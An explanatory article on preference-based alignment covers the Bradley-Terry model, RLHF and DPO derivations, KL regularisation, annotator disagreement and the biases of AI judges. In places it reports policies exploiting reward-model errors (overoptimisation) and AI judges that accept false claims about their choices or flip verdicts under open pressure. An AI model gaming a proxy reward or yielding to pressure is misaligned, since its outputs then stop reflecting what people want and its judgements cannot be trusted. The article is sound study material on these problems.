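# Preference dataset construction and regularisation budgets in language model alignment

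## How a model is trained on preferences

Preference-based alignment adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. A person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes responses like the better one more probable, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting version. This stage normally follows pre-training, in which the model learns language from a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses.

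The method's core statistical model is a way of ranking items from paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) helped make reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the standard procedure for language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method with fewer steps, followed in 2023.

### One prompt, two responses, one label

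*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that, as of its last update, the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer.

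A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. A preference dataset is a long list of these pairs. Comparisons are popular partly because most people can pick the better of two answers faster than they can write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

The label also doesn't show why the user preferred one answer. GPT-4's answer is correct while the other is out of date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and any of these qualities could have led the user to prefer it.

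The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Since a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model.

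### From labels to a reward

To learn from the label one needs an assumption about where it came from. The usual one is that each response has a hidden quality score, its reward r(x, y), and that the annotator perceives this score with some noise. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the standard formula from this picture. If the noise on each response is independent and follows a particular bell-like curve (the standard Gumbel distribution), the probability that the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

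P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward 2 higher than the Zuma answer. Then σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so about 88 annotators in 100 would choose Ramaphosa. The other 12 would choose Zuma, through inattention or because they like short answers. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and no gap gives an even split. A gap of 5 gives more than 99%, so improving the better response further barely changes the labels.

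The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by replacing the output layer with one that gives a single number. They fit it by making the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all the pairs,

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

This loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer, and 2.13 if the model scores it 2 points below. It is the loss of a logistic regression on the difference between two responses.

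The labels determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not mean that the first response is better. The size of a difference is meaningful, because a gap of 2 between responses to the same prompt always corresponds to an 88% preference for the higher-scoring one. A single label cannot determine that size, because the loss on one pair keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. The estimates stay finite because the same network weights have to fit thousands of other pairs, some of which favour a smaller or reversed gap, and because training stops.

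### How far the policy has moved

The penalty needs a measure of movement, and nearly everyone uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The divergence is calculated from the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is the average logarithm of this ratio over responses drawn from the policy, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A divergence of one nat means that these responses are, on (geometric) average, about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

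Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Here the average is taken over the policy's responses, so moving probability onto a response that the reference model would almost never give raises the divergence a lot, while dropping a response that the reference model often gave raises it rather little. SFT uses the opposite direction. Zeng and colleagues show that imitating an expert minimises a KL divergence averaged over the expert's responses, which pushes the model to keep some probability on everything the expert might write.

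### The RLHF objective and its solution

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the reward comes from the reward model and both terms are averages over prompts. The penalty weight β is a price, in units of reward per nat.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Without it, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring response to each prompt every time. The first reason matters more in what follows, because a policy that moves too far from those responses can score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes (overoptimisation).

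Developers optimise this objective with reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, so they cannot simply differentiate it. The most common algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small, clipped steps. In each round, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is subtracted from each score. For example, if a response has become three times as probable as it was at the start, its score is reduced by 1.1β. PPO then shifts probability towards the responses with the best net scores.

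The objective also has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Take one prompt. The quantity to maximise is the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(y) − β log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ].

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), the two terms merge into

log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) ].

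This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide by it. The correction introduces a term −log Z, which does not depend on π and so has no effect on the choice of policy. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the rescaled denominator, and that reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore

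π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the reference model can produce only the two answers about South Africa, and produces the Zuma answer four times in five. With a reward gap of 2, the solution multiplies the odds of the Ramaphosa answer by e^(2/β).

| β | Probability of the Ramaphosa answer | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
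|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | 1.61 |

At β = 1 the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, which equals the odds by which annotators favour the Ramaphosa answer. A smaller β raises them by a larger factor than the annotators' agreement implies. That may be desirable for a question of fact, but it is harder to defend for a matter of taste. The divergence in the last row is close to the maximum for a shift towards this answer, since a policy that always gives it has a divergence of log(1/0.20) = 1.61 nats.

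The formula depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β from one paper therefore means little in another unless the rewards are on the same scale. The formula also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model, whatever its reward.

Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z is a sum over all possible responses. Zeng and colleagues put the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 model at 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 different responses of 100 tokens.

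### Direct preference optimisation

DPO gets round the sum. Rafailov and colleagues read the solution backwards: if a reward determines a best policy, then a policy determines the reward for which it is best. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_opt and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The troublesome Z is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so when one puts this expression into it, Z cancels. What is left is the probability of a human preference in terms of two language models, with no reward model anywhere. Now put the policy in training, π, in the place of π_opt, and ask it to make the observed labels probable. The loss on one pair is

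−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

This is the same loss that fits a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Training uses the preference pairs, the policy and the frozen reference model, and requires no sampling or reinforcement learning. Lambert implements it in four lines of code in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF.

As before, a smaller β means the policy must move further from the reference model to fit the same labels. To express a reward gap of 2 with β = 1, the policy must raise the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of 7.4 relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, the same gap requires a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million.

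Each training step moves the network's weights in the direction

β × σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) ) × [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ],

where r̂ is short for β log(π/π_ref) and ∇ marks the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The middle factor sets how hard. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both values of r̂ are zero, and every pair has a weight of one half. Once the policy favours the chosen response by 2 the weight drops to 0.12, while a pair that it has the wrong way round by 2 gets 0.88. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder method without this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

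Training can lower the loss while making the chosen response less likely, because the loss depends on the margin between the two responses and ignores their absolute probabilities. If both start at 1%, and the chosen response falls to 0.8% while the rejected one falls to 0.1%, the margin grows by about 2 and the loss goes down. The lost probability goes to other responses. Lambert shows the chosen response's probability drifting down in this way in a training run of Olmo 1B, a small open model. This could not happen with only two possible answers, as in the table above, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on two-answer examples.

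For any positive β, the DPO loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin widens, just as a reward model's loss does, so β does not cap the margin. The penalty in DPO has an effect only to the extent that other pairs, noisy labels or early stopping limit the margin.

RLHF and DPO provably have the same solution if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent any policy, and there are enough pairs of the right kind. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that neither method is better in general. In their view, a separate reward model can be the better choice when data are scarce or these assumptions are doubtful, and DPO is most attractive when the policy network can capture the structure of the preferences.

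The assumption about the pairs matters most here. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that if an excellent response never appears in the comparisons, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. This result is idealised, because a real network shares its weights among all responses. A step on one pair therefore shifts the probabilities of many other responses, as the falling probability of the chosen response shows. But no label controls those shifts, so DPO still has no direct way to promote a good response that is missing from the comparisons.

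### Where the responses come from, and what the reward stands for

Pairs are on-policy if their responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from other models or from people. The PRISM pair is off-policy for any model other than the two that wrote it. In the textbook version of DPO, the reference model generates both responses, so the pairs are on-policy at the first step and become gradually less so as training changes the model.

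Developers often prefer to reuse an existing dataset. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations released by Anthropic, each ending with a pair of responses from an unknown language model. Because they had no access to that model, they first fine-tuned their own on the chosen responses, so that the reference model would at least assign reasonable probability to the kind of text in the pairs.

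RLHF with PPO is a mixed case. The policy generates new responses in every round, so the reward model scores text from the current policy. But the reward model learned from older human labels, which may be for quite different text.

The proxy reward is the learned score that training optimises, and the gold reward is the true quality that the score should track. Nobody can normally compute the gold reward, so researchers who want to study the difference use a model in its place. Rafailov and colleagues did this with the task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, using an existing sentiment classifier as the gold reward. The classifier labelled pairs of continuations, and the researchers trained policies on those labels with various methods. They recorded each policy's gold reward and KL divergence at regular intervals over 22 training runs.

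In a sentiment-generation test where a classifier supplied the gold reward, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence from the reference model. It even beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version had no proxy error, so its shortfall must come from the optimisation, and disappointing RLHF results are not necessarily the reward model's fault. The task was narrow, however, and the model, GPT-2-large, was small. For summaries and dialogue, where no classifier could provide the true reward, the evaluation used GPT-4 to judge which response was better.

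In the South African president example, a third response might be a long, heavily hedged answer that lists several politicians and refers the user to official sources. Suppose the reference model produces it one two-hundredth as often as the Ramaphosa answer, but the reward model, trained on many pairs in which the longer and more cautious answer won, scores it 5 points higher. With β = 2, the optimal policy still produces the hedged answer only about 6% as often as the Ramaphosa answer. With β = 1, the figure is 74%, and with β = 0.5, the hedged answer is 110 times as common as the correct one.

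Whether those 5 points are deserved depends on the data, specifically on whether annotators ever compared an answer of this kind with a short correct one. How much the policy acts on them depends on β. Where the comparisons have made the reward reliable, a weak penalty does no harm and a strict one keeps the policy from making full use of good labels. Elsewhere, a weak penalty lets the policy exploit the reward's errors. Choosing the pairs and choosing the penalty are therefore both part of deciding how far a given set of comparisons justifies moving the model.

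## What a human preference label measures

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a preference label is a noisy measurement of quality. Whether this assumption holds depends on how the comparison was conducted and whether the person had a preference to report.

### How developers collect comparisons

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's collection of about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Two contractors recruited the annotators, who needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts, work experience as a software engineer for coding prompts, and fluency in the relevant language for non-English prompts.

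Each annotator read a conversation with two candidate replies from different models, rated the pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. The guidelines defined in advance part of what "better" meant, by telling annotators to mark down replies in the wrong language and, for code, to consider whether it had enough comments to be readable.

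The scale has no midpoint. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used it earlier and left out ties to discourage annotators from staying neutral. Annotators who saw no difference had to choose one response anyway, unless both were too bad to compare. Other projects allow ties or show more responses at once. For the Community Alignment dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) showed annotators four responses and asked for the best.

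Preference labels partly reflect how the annotation was set up. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%, either because annotators favoured what they had read last or because stronger models supplied the second response more often. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one contractor's annotators mostly expressed strong preferences, while the other's, who handled the multilingual prompts, expressed weak ones more often. The contractors may have trained people differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier. A reward model trained on preference strength would fit a contractor's rating habits as if they were differences between the responses.

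Some labels come from ordinary use. If someone edits an email drafted by a writing assistant, the edited text is presumably better than the draft. Users have a stake in the result that paid annotators lack, but they may stop editing once the text is good enough. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) trained on pairs of drafts and edited texts with DPO in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. A language model played the user and edited texts to fit hidden preferences. When it fixed only some of the faults, DPO worked better than imitating the edited texts. When it fixed all of them, imitation worked better for summaries, and the model's output needed more editing after DPO than before training.

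Datasets built from online forums, such as Stanford Human Preferences and Stack Exchange Preferences, use readers' votes on competing answers. A vote total also depends on how many people saw each answer, so it is a less direct comparison than a side-by-side choice.

### How often annotators agree

Raw agreement overstates how consistent annotators are, because two people choosing between two responses by coin toss would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Two people who agree on 80% of choices, where chance gives 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" more than one between adjacent ratings. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same principle to larger groups.

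In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets that had been released with only combined labels. Smaller studies report agreement figures for other tasks: *TaP* (2025) for pairs of answers from two models, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) for answers from six models, and *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) for writing judged on qualities such as engagement. The UPHELD dataset, from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), covers replies within conversations.

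| Dataset or study | Task | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Choose between two replies, ties allowed | 4 per pair | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Rate each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 | 3–5 per pair | Weighted kappa 0.39 for the implied preferences |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Choose between two replies, no ties | 3–5 per pair | Weighted kappa 0.49 before filtering, 0.88 after |
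| HelpSteer3-Preference | The same, with specialist annotators | 3–5 per pair | Weighted kappa 0.89 after filtering |
| *TaP* | Choose between two answers, 300 pairs | Compared two at a time | Nearly 80% raw agreement |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Choose between two answers, ties allowed, 120 pairs | 5, after removal of an outlier | Alpha 0.47 |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Compare writing from two models | 7 | Alpha 0.07 |
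| UPHELD | Judge a model's reply in a conversation | 5 per turn | All five agree on about 25% of items |

Much of the agreement in the highest figures comes from filtering. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Nvidia kept the three closest labels for each pair, dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, and then dropped pairs whose average label was near zero. Keeping the three closest of five labels would raise kappa even if everyone answered at random. Similar filtering, along with the removal of unreliable annotators, raised agreement on the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024) from 0.47 to 0.71. A kappa of 0.89 therefore measures the consistency of the labels that were kept, and is weak evidence of how much people agree.

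Annotators would sometimes disagree even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true. With the reward gap of 2 from the South African example, each annotator picks the better answer 88% of the time, so two annotators agree 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of the time. That is about the rate in *TaP*. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues reused. By the same arithmetic, each side would pick the better response about 75% of the time. But a population split by taste or careless annotators could also produce 63% agreement.

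### Mistakes, differences and unsettled preferences

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Averaging reliably cancels out only the random variation.

Mistakes are the easiest case. In PRISM, where people also gave replies numerical scores, one annotator scored a reply that merely repeated the prompt 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suspect that the annotator had not read the reply carefully. Averaging across annotators works well against such mistakes if they are independent. When each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Averaging does not correct a mistake that most annotators make, such as missing a subtle error in a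 proof.

Other disagreements reflect differences in what people want. In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply covers the considerations in 356 words, the other is a 53-word answer that it depends on the recipient, and neither is the wrong choice. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples of these pairs that they read, differences over length contributed to 38% and 44% of cases respectively, while errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%. The seven annotators with an alpha of 0.07 may be a similar case. Six of them made overall choices that fairly closely followed their own ratings on at least one quality, which suggests that they weighed the qualities differently rather than guessing.

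Averaging over such differences gives the majority's taste, and the Bradley-Terry model fits the same rewards whether people are divided or unsure. If 60% of people firmly want the long answer and 40% firmly want the short one, the reward gap is 0.4, the same as if every person chose the long one 60% of the time. If the reference model gives only these two answers, equally often, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 gives the long one 98% of the time.

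Reward models also tend to predict too large a gap between two responses when annotators disagree about them. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.22 where they disagreed. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem.

On some questions, a person has no settled preference. One PRISM annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judged them again three days later. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but the 59% comes from only 29 pairs, too few to distinguish it from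 chance.

When annotators have no clear preference but must pick a response, their choices split evenly if nothing biases them, and the reward model correctly learns to score the two responses about equally. If layout or wording biases their choices, more labels give a more precise estimate of that bias. A tie option would catch some of these cases, which a forced choice records in the same way as clear preferences. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When both annotators picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

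### The choice-blindness experiments

Psychologists have known since 2005 that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the photograph they chose for the one they rejected, and will even explain why they chose the rejected one. Wu applied this test of "choice blindness" to preference labelling.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of HH-RLHF responses. After some pairs, they saw a single response labelled as their choice and were asked why it was better. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap in 18 of these 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never noticed. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to share a name with the planet Venus, but praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as specific and accurate.

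The swap came after the choice, so it did not alter the label that a real project would have stored. Ordinary annotation also does not hide one response and ask for an explanation of the other. The experiment shows that people monitor their choices poorly, but not that the choices were arbitrary. The written explanations support this narrower conclusion, since they described the response the person had chosen in 34.5% of cases and the swapped one in 21%. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either response.

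Wu then tried the same trick on fifteen AI judges, using 200 pairs. Each judge chose a response and gave reasons, and in the next message Wu calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some judges relied on their earlier reasons, which were still in view. When Wu had the judges first give only a choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

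Open pressure was far more effective. When told that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the judges changed their verdicts in a median of 91% of cases. These models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are much less capable than those of late 2026. A labelling run also normally collects one verdict without challenging it, so the result matters most for judges that see someone else's opinion along with the pair.

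To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of its 160,800 training labels. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy on held-out pairs was much less sensitive. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

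Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, with the uncorrupted reward model as the gold reward. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The failure is expected, since labels that are half wrong at random contain no information. The rising scores show that a proxy reward can improve steadily without measuring anything of value.

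### Are the labels genuine preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues make a broader case against taking labels at face value. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences about the responses, that the task captures those preferences, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal.
2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, construct an opinion on the spot, or read the question in different ways. To one annotator "helpful" means informative, to another emotionally supportive.
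3. Such failures are most likely on unfamiliar, abstract or value-laden questions, and alignment increasingly depends on judgements of that kind.
4. Existing datasets contain the inconsistencies that these failures would produce.
5. The inconsistencies lean in one direction, so averaging does not remove them.

They conclude that developers should find out whether labels are preferences before deciding how to combine them.

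Decades of survey research support the second premise. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. The third premise is plausible, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably elicit stable preferences.

For the fourth premise, the researchers looked for cases where one annotator had scored near-identical material twice. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, they differed by that much in 36% of pairs of similar prompts. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The researchers also examined 44 PRISM cases where an annotator's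 scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of these 44 cases to the annotator having no real attitude and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. This evidence comes from numerical scores, which can drift in a way that a choice between two visible responses cannot.

The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which has the weakest support. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room for a 15-point inconsistency, so strict annotators may look consistent whether or not their views are settled. Ghafouri and colleagues also have not shown that filtering improves a reward model.

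The best reply is that labels do not have to be individually sound, because a reward model learns from the average of thousands. For random errors this is provably right. Suppose accurate labels would favour a response with probability p, and random errors reverse a fraction f of them. The observed probability is then

(1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

As long as f is below one half, the response that people prefer still receives most of the labels. With 20% of labels reversed, an 88% preference shrinks to 73%, and the reward gap falls from 2 to about 1. At a fixed β, the policy then moves less than accurate labels would justify, which is an error on the cautious side. The halved reward gaps in Wu's experiment are roughly what random noise should produce. Noise does do harm when data are limited. With 30% of labels reversed at random, Wu's smaller reward model disagreed with the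 uncorrupted one on 20% of pairs.

Systematic labelling errors can reverse a measured preference that random errors at the same rate would only weaken. Suppose 60% of accurate labels would favour a short answer over a long one. If random errors reverse 30% of the labels, the short answer still wins 54% of comparisons. If instead 30% of the labels come from people who pick the longer answer without reading, the short answer wins only 42%, and collecting more labels increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

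Wu's data also support this. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps made the smaller model disagree with the uncorrupted one on 40% of pairs, twice as many as reversing the same number at random. Unsettled preferences alone would corrupt the labels less, since people without a preference would presumably split on close pairs rather than all choose the worse response.

The reply therefore holds where errors are unrelated to the content of the responses. Developers can sometimes arrange this, for example by shuffling the order of the two responses so that a bias toward the second one cancels out over many pairs. Shuffling cannot cancel a bias toward length or a confident tone, because those are part of the response wherever it appears. Developers can learn more about errors of that kind by repeating some questions in different words than by adding labels, though they will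 still miss a bias that an annotator applies consistently.

### Whose preferences the labels represent

When people's preferences differ, the average preference depends on who takes part. HH-RLHF draws on 115 annotators, with one per prompt, so it can't be used to measure how widely others share a preference. PRISM recruited 1,500 people but also has only one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten of them answered each of 2,582 prompts.

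Labels from a representative group of annotators can still miss what people want if the responses are too alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, no choice among them can reveal what the first group wants. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using responses written to express different values, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

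Labels also cost money, so someone has to decide whose to buy. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a model to predict each person's choices from a profile, then spend a limited budget on replacing some predictions with real labels. Their method ranks possible purchases by the product of the prediction's expected error, a priority weight for the person, and a factor that is larger for people whom the current labels represent badly. They prove that maximising average accuracy can fail a group even when the budget could have met every group's needs.

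In the tests, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the population raised the accuracy of that group's labels by 9 to 10 points. It also shifted more than a third of the budget to the group and left others worse represented. When the method also gave strong extra weight to badly represented people, the favoured group still gained about 4 points, and the overall average fell by at most 0.2 points.

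Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on a mixture of 20% true labels and 80% predictions. These policies achieved 75–86% of the improvement in average accuracy that a full set of true labels would have given. The people were invented personas with synthetic preferences. Varying the priorities, which the researchers did in two collections, changed accuracy for the personas used in training by at most 0.13 points. Choosing the labels that the model was likely to predict wrongly made more difference than choosing whom to favour.

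## Labels produced by AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a human annotator. In Liu and colleagues' statistical terms, the judge's probability of preferring a response replaces a person's. Its labels are faster and cheaper to collect, and they avoid the errors human annotators make when they get bored and skip the reading. But the judge has its own biases, and when one model labels a whole dataset, its errors tend to be in the same direction, so they do not average out.

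### Constitutional AI, RLAIF and UltraFeedback

Anthropic first tested the idea in Constitutional AI (2022), which trained a model to be harmless using a written list of principles. In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own responses to follow the principles, then learned to imitate the rewrites. In the second, it generated two responses to each prompt, and an AI judge picked the one that better followed the principles. A reward model learned from these choices. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the change, people still defined good behaviour, but by writing general rules instead of labelling individual pairs.

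Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with preference labels from an AI model instead of humans. A 2024 comparison found that human evaluators had no significant preference between RLAIF and RLHF models on summarisation and helpful dialogue, and rated the RLAIF model more harmless.

UltraFeedback (2023) applied AI labelling to general instructions. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer on several qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Many later open datasets use the same method.

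### From a prompt to a preference pair

Labelling starts with instructions to the judge. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description of the task, the user's principles for judging it, and a few solved examples, optionally with reasoning. For the question about South Africa's president, one principle might be that a correct and current answer is better than a longer one. Without principles, the judge applies whatever notion of quality it learned in training.

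The judge then either scores each response separately or sees two together and picks one. Scoring four responses takes four calls, while comparing all six pairs in both orders takes twelve. However, judges often give similar responses the same score, so *TaP* uses pairwise comparison, with at least five models labelling each pair.

Developers turn scores into pairs by matching a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. If four responses score 8, 6, 6 and 3, five of the six possible pairs have a winner, and developers discard the tied pair. Some developers use no judge and instead treat the larger model's response as the better one.

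Simple instructions may work best for AI judges. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had Llama-3.1-70B label responses in six ways, built the same number of pairs from each set of labels, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs with DPO. The starting model averaged 34.0 across five benchmarks. Scoring each response separately from 0 to 9 raised this to 43.5, scoring two responses side by side raised it to 41.5, and side-by-side scoring with explanations and detailed guidelines raised it to 40.3. Nearly half of the advantage of separate scoring over simple side-by-side scoring comes from MT-Bench, where another AI judge grades the answers, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

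He and colleagues also found that taking the judge's single most probable score beat averaging five random samples by 1.9 points. This is surprising, since averaging normally reduces noise. Averaging may do worse because it breaks ties, turning near-identical responses into pairs with an arbitrary winner.

### Position, length and style

Many judges favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this in 21 judges by showing them each pair of responses in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first response half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 19 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.2. Frontier models did better as a group, though GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points.

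Rerunning a judge does not expose position bias, because a judge that always leans towards one position is very consistent. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95.

The bias also changes with the material. GPT-4o-mini was off by less than 5 points in that audit, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found a bias towards the first response in all five languages. In English, judges who saw each pair in both orders picked whichever response came first both times in 19% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 2%. In Hindi the figures were 12% and 6%.

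The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge about each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time, then average the scores or discard pairs whose verdict flips. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 25–50% of verdicts flipped, so discarding can remove a lot of data. Showing each pair once in random order, as with human annotators, takes half as many queries and turns the bias into random noise.

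Estimates of length bias in AI judges conflict. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in response length and the verdict for every judge. *PRIMEAPE* compared judges with people and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 10 points more, while two small models favoured them by about 2 points less. Both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B had passed the correlation test. That test ignores how often people would have picked the longer response, so the comparison with people is more informative for preference data.

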